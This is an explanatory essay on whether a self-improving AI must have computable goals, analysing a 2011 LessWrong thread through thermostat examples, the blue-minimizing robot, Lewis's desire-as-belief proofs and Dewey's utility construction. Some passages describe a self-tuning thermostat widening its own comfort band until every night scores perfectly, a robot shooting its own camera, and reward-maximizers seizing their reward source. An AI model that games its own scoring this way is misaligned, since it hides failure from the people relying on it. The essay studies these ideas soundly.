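# Must a self-improving AI have computable goals?

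## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A self-improving AI is an AI system that changes its own program, its parameters (the adjustable numbers that shape its behaviour) or its successor so that it scores better by some standard. People who try to predict how such a system would behave often begin by asking what it would be trying to achieve. One very general answer comes from a short argument, the argument from volition: an AI that improves itself has volition, or will; whatever has volition has goals; and because the AI is a program, those goals must be computable. Goals are computable if some program could take any course of events described to it and work out in finite time, to any desired accuracy, how well those events meet the goals.

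The argument comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. On 9 November 2011, a user called cousin_it posted a short plea for help there, titled *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*. It began with two quotations that cousin_it no longer understood. The first was from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that self-improving systems will have a motive to make their goals explicit. The second was from *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with "shallow insights" would build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, while its values drift somewhat, until it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own improvements and its values "freeze (forever)".

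cousin_it could not see why they would. Suppose that a program has no goal-directed design and merely happens to make intelligent decisions, which observers can interpret as serving certain goals. Such a program "has no particular reason to stabilize its goals". Humans find it natural to talk of working out what they really want, because they have a word for goals and think in words. A machine that does not think in words might stay as haphazard as it was, only with far more computing power.

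A commenter whose name the page doesn't show (here called "the proponent") replied that cousin_it was the one reading verbal understanding into a mechanical process. The proponent argued that if an AI has values, they must exist in some medium that its calculations can use. Once the AI starts to improve itself, it will use its existing goals to judge which goals are better. An AI that values becoming a better paperclip maker will also come to value having that value, and this feedback will anchor it to a particular set of goals. The proponent added that all this "can, quite easily, be expressed in mathematical / computational terms", though the proponent could not do so.

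Readers voted the comment down, and the proponent asked why. One reader suspected that part of the reason was the last remark, which claimed that something non-trivial could be expressed mathematically but neither did so nor cited anyone who had. The proponent thought this unfair, because someone who isn't a physicist can still say that a physicist could calculate his relativistic mass. The reader, a mathematician, replied that it wasn't obvious there was any useful way to make the statement precise. Physicists have a formula for relativistic mass, but nobody in the thread could point to one for goals. The closest the proponent came was to describe goals as a graph of nodes that keep adjusting one another's weights. The mathematician found this a little better, but called it a property that people want goal systems to have and saw no reason why every goal system would have it.

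The proponent replied to that doubt with the argument from volition. The proponent wrote that any AI that runs on computation has a framework for computing, that an AI with volition has goals, and that a recursively improving AI has volition, so "by definition" it has computable goals. The proponent added that the mathematical terms "need not be practically useful", just as a proof of concept need not be a finished product.

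A sceptic then doubted that anyone could formalise "goal", or that the claim would hold in general even if someone did. The sceptic argued that a program might contain a limit on self-modification that it cannot remove, or might have no such limit but be bad at modifying itself. Humans, too, have goals and some capacity to change themselves, yet they seldom end up devoted to a single aim. The proponent answered that values are just beliefs about what ought to be, and that researchers already write beliefs down as Bayesian networks, which are graphs of linked probabilities. The sceptic replied that a programmer might find it simpler to install a black box that takes a proposed action and returns yes or no, with the rest of the system unable to see inside.

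### A thermostat and its goals

The terms in this dispute apply even to a simple thermostat program that switches the heater on below 19 °C, switches it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The thermostat is an agent in the minimal sense used in decision theory, a system that receives observations (temperatures) and chooses actions (on or off). Its policy is the rule that gives its action for each history of actions and observations. The history matters because at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last.

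An outcome is a state or course of the world that the agent's actions may bring about. For the thermostat, the outcome is the room's temperature through the night, not the clicks of the switch. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the owner counts each minute outside 19 to 21 °C as −1, a night with 30 such minutes has a utility of −30. This function is computable because a few lines of code can calculate any night's utility from its temperature log.

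When results are uncertain, decision theorists average the utilities of the possible results, weighting each by its probability. This average is called the expected utility. If leaving the heater off has a 70% chance of causing no bad minutes and a 30% chance of causing 40, its expected utility is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−40) = −12. If switching the heater on is certain to overshoot for 10 minutes, its expected utility is −10, so switching it on is the better choice.

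The simple thermostat does no such calculation. Its program contains two trigger temperatures but no description of a comfortable room. Comfort is at most an implicit goal that an observer ascribes to the device based on its behavior. The robot in another LessWrong essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, is similar. It fires a laser when it sees blue, which makes it, in the essay's words, "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

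A second thermostat could store the owner's count as a formula, predict the night's temperatures with the heater on and with it off, and take the action with the higher expected utility. Its goal would be explicit because its own decision process reads and uses the formula. A commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* divided the classic expected-utility maximiser the same way, into a part that evaluates possible states of the world and a part that works out how to act on the world.

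The two thermostats behave differently if an electrician mistakenly connects the switch to an air conditioner. The simple thermostat will keep cooling a cold room all night, because its rule has not changed. If the predicting thermostat corrects its predictions from what it observes, it will learn that "on" makes the room colder and leave the switch off.

A third thermostat improves itself. Each morning it shifts its trigger temperatures by a fraction of a degree, and keeps the change if the next night has fewer bad minutes. The count of bad minutes is its standard of improvement, the test for whether a change is better. That test can be inside the device or outside it, as when the owner reads the log and approves each change.

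### Where the argument could fail

With as little repair as possible, the proponent's argument comes to this:

1. An AI that recursively improves itself has a direction, and so has volition.
2. Whatever has volition has goals.
3. An AI is a computation, so whatever goals it has are computable.
4. Therefore a self-improving AI has computable goals.

The original comment joins "volition" to "direction" with only a semicolon, and the argument depends on whether the two words mean the same thing. The self-tuning thermostat has a direction, since it has fewer bad minutes from week to week, but few people would say it has a will. If volition means only direction, premise 1 is easy to defend, but premise 2 has to cover thermostats. It may even have to cover a leaf on the wind, which a commenter elsewhere in the thread said can be described as optimising the function of following the path that physics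 dictates. The commenter added that a theory broad enough to explain anything makes no useful predictions. If volition means will in the ordinary sense, premise 2 becomes plausible, but premise 1 needs a defence that the proponent never gave.

A possible defence appeared a day later in a comment on *No Basic AI Drives* (2011), a follow-up post by the LessWrong user XiXiDu. The comment described recursive self-improvement as "a goal in and of itself", which somebody has to define for the machine. On that view, every self-improving system has at least one goal. But this defence covers only systems whose designers made improvement an aim. It leaves out those that improve because someone outside keeps the better versions.

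Premise 1 is also unclear about which systems it covers. The sceptic had never seen a good definition of a "self-improving" program and suspected that there was no easy one. The sceptic's example was a much stronger version of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, that could pass the Turing test and improve itself by fetching new information from the internet. Choosing what to read changes the program's internal state, as does choosing what code to load, and the sceptic knew of no definition that separates code from data.

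The thermostat has the same problem. Changing the number 19 to 18.5 is a change of data if the number is in a settings file and a change of code if it is in the program text, but the heater behaves the same either way. If the thermostat reads its whole rule from a file, there is no clear distinction between data and code, because anyone who edits the file has rewritten the policy.

The proponent offered two conditions instead of a definition. A self-improving machine must be able to examine its own code, and it must be able to produce a target state. The first condition relies on the boundary around "code" that the sceptic had just questioned. The second builds into the definition what premises 1 and 2 were meant to establish, because a target state is already a goal, or very nearly one. Another commenter made much the same complaint about the two quotations at the top of the thread, calling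 them correct only in the sense that "P implies P" is correct.

One can drop the boundary and call a system self-improving if its operation changes it in a way that raises its score. This definition includes Watson with its web pages and the thermostat with its log. It also includes code-tidying tools, which programmers have run on the tools' own source code for decades, as a commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out. A claim that every self-improving system has volition would then be hard to defend, because it must also hold for these systems.

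Premise 3 goes from the fact that the system computes to a claim about its goals. Hill, a computer scientist writing in *Communications of the ACM*, doubted that this step is straightforward even for a single desire. Programmers know how to write beliefs as formulae, but a desire involves bringing the world into line with it. That takes execution, and a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) defines actions without performing them. So a volition might have to be a running process rather than a program.

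The proponent avoided the difficulty by not requiring the terms to be useful. The AI's complete program can then always count as the computational expression of its goals, whatever they are. This makes the claim impossible to dispute, but it tells us nothing about the goals. The same criticism appears elsewhere in the thread, in a reply that was, judging by its content, probably the proponent's own. Someone had remarked that every process is mechanical, and the reply was that this is like saying every biological process is physical, which is trivially true and not very informative.

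### Four claims in one

Even if the argument were sound, it would not have answered the mathematician, who had asked why goal systems in general should settle down under self-improvement. The argument concludes only that the goals are computable. The proponent was defending four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that a self-improving AI has goals, that the goals are computable, that they are explicit, and that they are stable, meaning that they stay the same or nearly so while the system rewrites itself.

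A system can have a goal that is not computable. Suppose the owner can type any program into the thermostat at bedtime, and wants the heater on all night if and only if that program would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no program can correctly judge whether the night met the goal for everything the owner might type. The thermostat can still work towards the goal by running the typed program and switching the heater off if it stops. It will get some nights wrong, and no general method can find out which.

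Computable goals need not be explicit. The owner's count of bad minutes is easy to compute, and the simple thermostat keeps the count low without containing it. One commenter noted that bees store honey for the winter without knowing why. Another compared such goals to the factors of a composite number, which always exist but need not be specified to construct the number. The sceptic's black box is harder to classify. The goal is in the machine and affects its decisions, but the part that makes the decisions can only query the goal, not read it. Whether that goal counts as explicit depends on how strictly one defines "goal".

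Explicit goals don't have to be stable either. Suppose the self-tuning thermostat stores its comfort band in a file, and its morning adjustments can change that file as well as the trigger temperatures. Sooner or later it will try a wider band. The count of bad minutes falls, so it keeps the change, and after enough mornings the band runs from 0 to 40 °C and every night gets a perfect score. The goal was explicit and computable at each step. But the proponent's feedback loop also requires the system to evaluate a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and this thermostat evaluates the change by the new goals in the file.

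cousin_it came to a similar view by another route. After a private discussion with another user, Wei, cousin_it reported back under *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* that a self-improving AI built on shallow insights could destroy the world without ever going through a value freeze. The danger was no smaller for that, cousin_it added, and the point was probably a minor one.

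## Does having a will or a direction mean having goals?

Water running down a hillside and a hiker walking down to a village both have a direction, but only the hiker is aiming at something. Anyone who knows the slope can predict that the water will soon be lower. If a low ridge crosses both paths, the water collects behind it and stays there unless it rises high enough to spill over. The hiker climbs the ridge because she expects the climb to get her to the village, and she turns back if she hears that the village has flooded.

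The argument from volition needs the kind of direction a hiker has, but self-improvement guarantees at most the kind that water has. One commenter under *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* used the word "goal" broadly enough to cover both. The commenter wrote that plants act to maximise their offspring, so an observer can treat world domination as their goal, and that there can be direction without a conscious director. This is a reasonable way to model plants, since it helps predict what they will do without studying their chemistry. But the goal is part of the observer's model, and the plants would grow the same way if nobody had thought of it.

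Evolution is the natural process that most resembles self-improvement. When a hospital uses an antibiotic heavily, its bacteria tend to become resistant, though neither the bacteria nor the hospital aims at resistance. A program could improve itself in the same way, by copying itself with random changes and keeping whichever copy scores highest. Its scores would rise as long as useful changes turned up, even if nothing in the program predicted a higher score.

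The self-tuning thermostat is a little more like the hiker because it contains the test that determines which changes it keeps, but it never predicts how a night will go.

### Acting for a reason

The proponent's other step, from volition to goals, has much better support. Philosophers of action ask how the things a person does differ from the things that merely happen to her, and their best-known answers refer to aims. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, a man might answer that he is working a pump, that he is working it to fill the cistern of a house, and that he is filling the cistern to poison the people inside. Each answer names something he is trying to bring about.

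Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting consists of a desire and a belief, which together cause the action. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) gives a simple example. John moves his finger against a light switch because he wants to light the room and believes that moving his finger will do it. Michael Smith's *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) states a strong form of the view, on which bodily movements with any other kind of cause aren't actions. Philosophers call this the Humean view, after David Hume, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act. If this view is right, a will that leads to action always involves wanting things to be a certain way, which is having a goal in the ordinary sense.

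Some computer scientists build the same idea into software. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program keeps separate records of its beliefs (its information about the world), its desires (the outcomes it could pursue) and its intentions (what it has committed to doing). It reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, adopts a desire it can now pursue as an intention, and carries out the next step of a plan for it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suspected that this framework lay behind the claim that agents have goals, since BDI agents have them by definition. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an agent without goals, because it would be purely reactive and couldn't even anticipate questions and prepare answers.

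A definition of that kind applies only to programs that fit it, and we still have to check whether a given self-improving program does. The copying program above improves even though it has no store of desires, foresees nothing, and is reactive in the commenter's sense.

The same limit applies to a definition in Hill's essay in *Communications of the ACM*. Hill defines an act of volition as whatever yields a goal, so volition leads to goals by definition. But Hill looks for volition among a Turing machine's symbols, states and rules for moving between states, and doesn't find it. On Hill's account, the Go-playing program AlphaGo does not want to win, and what looks like its will is the result of a will that people had beforehand.

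### Actions with no further aim

People sometimes act on purpose without trying to achieve anything by it. Rosalind Hursthouse collected examples in 1991 and called them arational actions. Scarantino and Nielsen list six, including kicking a door out of anger, jumping up and down for joy, gouging holes in a hated person's photograph, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes out of grief. According to Hursthouse, in most such cases the person acts intentionally, doesn't believe the action is a means to something she values, and wouldn't have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

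Smith replied that the Humean can supply the missing belief. The widower wants to roll around in the clothes, and he believes that he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Smith found this explanation "distinctly unsatisfying" because it leaves open why anybody would want such a thing, so he added that grief disposes people to have desires of that sort. Peter Goldie tried to improve on this explanation by appealing to wishes. Jane, who hates Joan, wants to scratch out Joan's eyes but is too civilised to do it, so she imagines doing it and attacks a photograph of Joan. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine the attack and leave the photograph alone. They add that Goldie concedes some cases to Hursthouse, such as kicking a table, where the action doesn't stand for anything else the person would like to do.

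Scarantino and Nielsen think emotions can cause actions directly, without a belief and a desire in between. In their theory, an emotion is a tendency to act that takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. Some of the actions Hursthouse describes serve the emotion's goal. In others, the person redirects the action to a substitute, much as animals do when something blocks them.

Whoever wins this dispute, the kind of goal that remains is too weak for the argument from volition. Hursthouse agrees that the widower wants something, and Smith preserves the link between action and desire only by letting the action itself be the thing desired. If that is enough for a goal, then "whatever has volition has goals" comes close to "whoever does something on purpose does it on purpose". A system that judges changes to itself by its goals must be able to tell better results from worse ones,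 and a wish to roll around in some clothes gives it no way to do so.

Habits and rules raise the same problem, even without emotion. A woman who means to drive to the dentist turns off at her office because she turns there every morning. She steers, brakes and signals competently, but she isn't trying to get to the office. In *Action Explanation*, the philosopher Colin McGinn adds the example of sleepwalking, which he considers clearly an action, though the usual beliefs and desires are hard to find. He concludes that belief and desire influence the will but that the will is distinct from both.

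Rule-following can be fully deliberate. Suppose a man keeps his promises on principle and wouldn't break one even to get five other people to keep theirs. He isn't trying to maximize the number of promises kept in the world. His rule ranks his own options without ranking the states of the world that follow from them. He clearly has a will, but whether he has a goal depends on whether keeping his word counts as one.

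### The robot that shoots at blue

The robot in Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. It has only this rule and no goal, though anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things. Alexander puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine that aimed to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector, but the robot ignores the projector and always fires through the hologram.

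Next, Alexander imagines fitting a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow objects look blue to the camera. The robot starts shooting yellow things, and neither resists the lens nor corrects for it. He also imagines that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but can't read its code. The module's intelligence has no effect on what the laser does. The module might well decide that it is on a quest against blue, and then be horrified when the lens makes the robot shoot yellow things.

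One could still attribute a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, such as minimising whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except in the case of holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, where a curve is fitted so closely to every data point that it predicts nothing new. He argues that if anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's builders, and that the goal got lost when they turned it into code.

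A control engineer might object that the robot has a goal in the only sense engineers need, because it keeps the number of blue objects near zero in its normal surroundings. That is a good use of the word, but it also covers a simple thermostat, and we can't infer from it what the machine will do when its surroundings change, which is what people want to know about a self-improving AI.

The first commenter under the essay pointed out that the robot doesn't choose its actions for their effects on the future, as the hiker does when she climbs the ridge because of where the climb leads. Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, then described a robot that behaves like Alexander's but does choose its actions this way. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives blue cells negative utility. This robot does represent an aim, but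 the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, and it is unclear what the aim amounts to outside the model. One commenter suggested that, with a good enough model, this robot would find a mirror and fire its laser at its own camera, so that it never saw blue again. In familiar surroundings the two robots behave alike, so watching them there can't show which one represents an aim.

### What planning adds

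Defenders of the proponent's view can reasonably reply that kicked doors and blue-shooting robots are simple cases, and that nobody fears a machine that can only do simple things. One commenter in the thread found it hard to imagine an agent that does many different difficult things in a complex environment without forming goals and subgoals. General intelligence seems to need plans with many steps, which seem to need goals. To speed itself up, for instance, a program might have to find its slowest routine, write a replacement, test that the two give the same answers, and then switch over. Without some description of the result these steps should produce, the program would have no basis for ordering them or detecting when one has failed.

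It seems right that a machine couldn't plan its own redesign without some aim, but its plans need not all serve one goal. A route planner keeps a destination until the trip ends, then gets the next one from the driver. A system could be excellent at planning and get all its goals this way. Doubts about incentive like XiXiDu's, in the same thread, are about whether a system would use its abilities, since a human infant stripped of every drive might keep its full potential for intelligence but never use it.

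Even people who plan all day don't pursue their goals as decision theory describes. The thread's main critic of Omohundro gave the example of someone with an empty cupboard, who may plan hard to get dinner but won't kill his neighbour and fry the liver. Dinner is his goal in the ordinary sense, but not one he would maximise by any means. The critic's opponent answered that such a limit works much like a penalty inside a larger utility function. Whether one can always find such a function, and whether it would explain anything, are questions more about mathematics than about the will.

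Other commenters argued that competence already implies goals, since being competent means succeeding at something. cousin_it replied with the example of an agent that expertly saves people on Mondays and expertly kills them on Tuesdays. It seemed simpler to him to call this agent competent than to invent a goal for it. The others proposed that its goal was to maximize the number saved on Mondays plus the number killed on Tuesdays, and pointed out that an agent with that goal might rest on Monday if this let it kill more on Tuesday. Whether the agent makes such trades is a fair test of whether it has a goal or is following a rule to keep to its timetable regardless of the total.

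The planning argument therefore covers systems that improve themselves by working out which changes will help, but not those that improve by trial and selection. Evolution produced every animal on Earth without a plan, and the same critic noted that even the cleverest animals plan only minutes ahead, though they live for years.

### Are values beliefs about what ought to be?

If values are just beliefs about what ought to be, as the proponent remarks, then another way to give a machine goals might be to have it assign a probability to "this would be good" and revise that probability by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The philosopher David Lewis examined nearly this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) and concluded that it fails.

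Lewis imagined a department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, and Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Your belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis, who sided with Hume, answered that some desires are warm and some are cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate. But he also wanted to know whether the opposing view could be made precise.

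Lewis stated the desire-as-belief thesis as the equation V(A) = C(A°). Here A is any statement about the world, and A° (pronounced "A halo") is the statement that A is good. C is a rational person's credence, the probability she gives to a statement, and V is how much she desires a statement to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is 70% sure that A is good, the thesis implies that she desires A to degree 0.7.

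*Desire as Belief II* (1996) gives the simpler of Lewis's two refutations. It adds the assumption, called invariance, that learning A is true doesn't change how much an agent desires A. Suppose she learns A. By the equation, her desire for A now equals her new credence that A is good, which is her old credence that A is good given A. By invariance, her desire hasn't changed, so her old credence that A is good must have equaled her old credence that A is good given A. A and its goodness must therefore be independent, and they must stay independent whatever else she learns.

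Even if a statement and the claim that its truth would be good start out independent for someone, new information can make them dependent. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the council has closed the street to cars, or whether closing it is good, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Then a friend who knows the answers tells her that at least one of the two statements, "the street is closed" and "closing it is good", is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. Closing is good in two of those three, so her credence that it is good rises to 2/3. But closing is good in only one of the two combinations in which the street is closed, so her credence that it is good, given that the street is closed, is still 1/2. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses a different message, that the two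 statements are not both true, which also makes these two credences differ.

| What the resident has learned | Credence that closing is good | Credence that closing is good, given that the street is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one statement is true | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The statements are not both true | 1/3 | 0 |

Lewis's 1988 proof works even if she never becomes certain of anything. Suppose her credence that the street is closed and that closing is good rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while her credence in each of the other three combinations falls to 1/6. Her credence that closing is good is then 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If closure is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, decision theory sets its desirability at its average value over the cases where the street is closed. That is 1/2 divided by 2/3, the probability that the street is closed, or 3/4. The equation requires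 the credence and the desirability to be equal. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains the general proof. The credence changes as a linear function of the new probabilities, while the desirability changes as a ratio of such functions, so except in trivial cases some shift will make them unequal. Lewis thought that one had to give up either the thesis or Bayesian updating, and he gave up the thesis. That choice is awkward for the proponent, who liked the idea of values as beliefs precisely because Bayesian methods would apply to them.

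Most of the replies accept the arithmetic and object to something else. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) reject invariance, which they think conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the one Lewis himself was using. In that theory, the desirability of a statement measures how welcome it would be to learn that the statement is true. Suppose getting a job would leave someone 20 units better off than not getting it, and set the value of no news at 0. If her chances are even, the good news is worth +10 and the bad news −10, which average to 0. If she is already 90% sure of the job, the good news is worth only +2 and the bad news −18. Once she is certain of the job, the good news is worth nothing. So desirability does change as a statement becomes more probable, which contradicts the invariance premise of Lewis's simpler proof. The paper's 2015 draft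 argues that the restricted form of invariance in the 1988 proof has the same defect.

That doesn't save the original equation, because Stefánsson and Bradley also refute every version of it that allows only two levels of goodness. They defend a related claim from Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), that a rational person desires a thing according to its expected goodness. Broome proposed this as something both Humeans and their opponents should accept. If she thinks closing the street is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, she desires it to degree 6. This is much more natural than asking how sure she is that closing the street is good, without regard to how good. It also closely resembles expected utility, with the utilities coming from beliefs about goodness.

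Bradley and List keep the equation but restrict what it applies to. They separate facts from values, and consider a person whose credences about one are independent of her credences about the other. The resident started out like this, and if she learns only facts, such as what the council decided, her two columns stay equal. The trouble came from messages that tied a fact to a value. Bradley and List argue that nobody should expect invariance where facts and values are connected. A good doctor's choice of a treatment, for example, is evidence that the treatment is good, so one's desire for it ought to rise. This seems convincing, but it secures the equation only for an agent that never learns anything about what is good from its observations.

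Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but look for a way around them. The proofs assume that "A is good" remains the same statement while a person's credences change. If what counts as good depends partly on her state of mind, the statement's meaning can change with her credences, and the equation can still hold. Lewis anticipated this move and called it too easy, since one can always pick some statement afterwards that has the right probability. It would also be inconvenient for a program's designer, who can't store "A is good" once and rely on Bayes' rule to update its probability if its meaning changes with every update.

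*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) comes closest to the reply the proponent wanted. Let H be the statement that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the credence that A is good must equal the credence in H given A, so it is a conditional probability. The four combinations in the resident's example then misdescribe her, because they treat "closing is good" as a separate fact that could hold or fail whether or not the street closes. Replacing it with a conditional probability prevents the mismatch. Lewis could have answered with his older argument that no statement can always have a probability equal to a given conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument against the thesis, resting on disputed results.

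Campbell's version is easy to build. A programmer adds one node, "things turn out well", to a Bayesian network and fills in a table with the probability of that node for each course of events. The desirability of an action is then the probability of the node given the action. But the entries in the table serve as a utility function. The network itself only calculates probabilities, and a weather service could run it just to print them. They become a goal when another part of the program picks the action with the highest probability and carries it out. The sceptic's black box, which answers yes or no to each proposed action, can steer a machine without containing any beliefs about what is good.

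## Does running on a computer make an AI's goals computable?

The proponent's third premise was that an AI is a computation, so whatever goals it has are computable. Running on a computer makes the AI's policy computable, at least if the program always finishes choosing an action. Anyone with a copy of the program can feed it a history and see what it does next. But a policy isn't a goal, so the premise still requires an argument that an AI with a computable policy has computable goals.

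In a draft of *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey showed how to construct a utility function for any agent A. The function gives a complete history of actions and observations a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this utility will do exactly what A does.

### A utility function for any program

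Suppose A is a heater controller that runs for three steps. At each step it turns the heater on or off and then observes whether the room is cold or warm. It starts with the heater off. After that, it chooses "on" if its last observation was "cold" and "off" if it was "warm".

Each step has two possible actions and two possible observations, which makes four combinations, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. In a history with a utility of 1, the three observations can be anything, but they leave only one choice for each action, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such histories. Each row of this table covers two of them, because the third observation comes after the last action and can be either of the two.

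| First observation | Second observation | Actions that earn a utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cold | cold | off, on, on |
| cold | warm | off, on, off |
| warm | cold | off, off, on |
| warm | warm | off, off, off |

The other 56 histories get 0. Suppose an agent that maximises this utility has seen "cold" once and assigns a 90% probability to seeing it again. If it switches the heater on and keeps copying A, its utility will be 1 whatever it sees, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. If it leaves the heater off, the history no longer matches and its utility will be 0 whatever it sees. The agent would therefore make the same choice whatever probability it assigned to seeing "cold" again.

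The utility function is easy to compute. A program runs A on the start of the history, compares A's action with the recorded one, and repeats this for each later step. The check always finishes if A halts on every history, and it always gives the same answer if A is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. If A tosses coins, we can treat the tosses as observations, which makes the rest of A deterministic.

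If histories are endless, the utility function needs a small change, because no finite check can rule out a later mismatch. The utility can be 1 − 1/2ⁿ if the first mismatch comes at step n, and 1 if there is never a mismatch. Checking the first 20 steps then gives the utility to within about a millionth.

So if an AI is deterministic and always halts, it has a computable utility function in Dewey's sense, and the third premise is true in that sense.

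### Does the function explain anything?

A commenter on *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* cited Dewey's result as proof that humans are utility maximisers too. The commenter wrote that the result covers every computable agent, and that people who deny that it covers them probably want to seem mysterious and wonderful.

Elsewhere on LessWrong, a critic compared this kind of utility function to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. To choose an action, Dewey's maximiser runs A to find out what A would do, labels that action with a 1, and then picks the action labelled 1. It would behave the same way without the last two steps. A defender answered that those steps are essential, because without them the machine would not be a utility maximiser, and nobody would have proved that a utility maximiser can imitate any computable agent.

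The defender is right about the proof, but the critic is right that the utilities contribute nothing to it. Dewey himself called the construction trivial. His draft argued that agents that maximise a reward signal share a pattern of behaviour, since they have a motive to take control of whatever sends the reward. Dewey used the construction to show that agents that maximise a utility function of their history share no such pattern, because every agent belongs to that class. We therefore learn nothing about how a machine will behave from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

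For example, the utility function can't help someone predict whether the heater controller will switch on after a cold reading. It gives "on" a 1 only if A would choose "on", so they would need to know A's choice already. The controller also can't make a mistake by this standard, because even if a bug made it heat the room in a heatwave, that choice would earn the top score.

Goals in this sense also can't change over time. The self-tuning thermostat's whole program, including the routine that edits its comfort band, is a single rule that maps histories to actions. Dewey's recipe gives that rule one utility function, which stayed the same even as the thermostat kept widening its band and seemed to lose its original goal. Assigning goals this way therefore doesn't help predict whether a self-improving AI will keep its goals.

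The defenders' best reply was that a modelling tool doesn't have to predict anything. A map grid is useful because it can record the position of any town, even though the grid alone doesn't show where the towns are. The commenter who had cited Dewey considered it an advantage that optimisation can represent any system, because this lets people compare what two agents want even if the agents work differently inside. Predictions come later, when somebody chooses a particular function, such as the one that has water moving downhill.

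The critic in that thread granted all this, but pointed out that it doesn't help us predict what an AI will do if we don't know its goals. The commenter then suggested listing goal-directed systems in order of simplicity and looking for behaviour shared by those with simple goals. The order matters, much as whether half of all integers are even depends on the order in which you list them.

This suggestion is sensible, but it relies on the goal being simple, and Dewey's construction doesn't produce a simple goal. A goal like "move downhill" is much shorter than a description of where every drop of water goes. Dewey's function is usually a little longer than the agent it describes, because it contains the agent's program plus a few lines for the comparison. It also scores the agent's own actions, and a utility function that scores only outcomes is harder to find.

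### Three grades of expressibility

The proponent claimed that an AI's goals can be expressed in mathematical or computational terms. That could mean that a formula for the goals exists, that someone can write it, or that a machine can use it to make decisions.

Suppose a collector has tastes in black-and-white pictures 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. Each of the 10,000 pixels is black or white, so there are 2^10,000 possible pictures, or about 10^3010. A table with a number for how much the collector likes each picture would record these tastes completely. A program could look up any picture in the table, so this utility function is computable. But the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store the table, let alone fill it in.

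Some tastes don't need a table. If the collector just likes dark pictures, a program can count the black pixels. Most possible tastes have no such shortcut. Even if the collector only likes or dislikes each picture, there are 2 to the power of 2^10,000 possible tastes, but fewer than 2 to the power of a trillion programs shorter than a trillion bits. So almost every taste needs a program at least a trillion bits long. The same count with larger numbers shows that almost every taste needs a program too long for anyone to store.

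A table also exists for the goals of any agent with limited sensors and a limited lifetime, because such an agent has only finitely many possible histories. This applies even to the uncomputable goal described earlier, of keeping the heater on if and only if a program that the owner types in would run forever. If the owner can type at most 1,000 characters, there are finitely many programs, and each either stops or doesn't, so a complete table of right answers exists. Nobody knows how to fill it in, since some of those programs would search for counterexamples to unsolved conjectures. If "computable" means only that a formula exists, then calling the goals of a real, finite AI computable doesn't exclude any goal it could have.

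Being able to write a formula is also different from being able to use one. No programmer could write by hand a formula for which of the collector's pictures look like a cat, but a neural network trained on labelled pictures can learn one that sorts them fairly well. People can also write formulas that no machine could ever finish evaluating.

Dewey's function meets all three standards. It exists, a programmer who has A's code can write it in a few lines, and a machine can use it if it has the computing resources to run A again. So we can fully express an agent's goal and still learn nothing about the agent from it.

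### Happiness and paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness therefore has to define it, ultimately using terms the language does contain, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom concluded that writing out human goals in full "appears to be hopelessly out of reach".

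Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, agrees with Bostrom about happiness and thinks that simpler goals have the same problem. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Petersen argues that its programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at once, and clips in a computer simulation. Showing the AI a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help, because the programmers would still have to specify whether "like it" refers to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. One of these decisions affects how dangerous the AI would be. If something counts as a paperclip only when somebody could use it to clip paper, the AI has a reason to spare some paper and some people.

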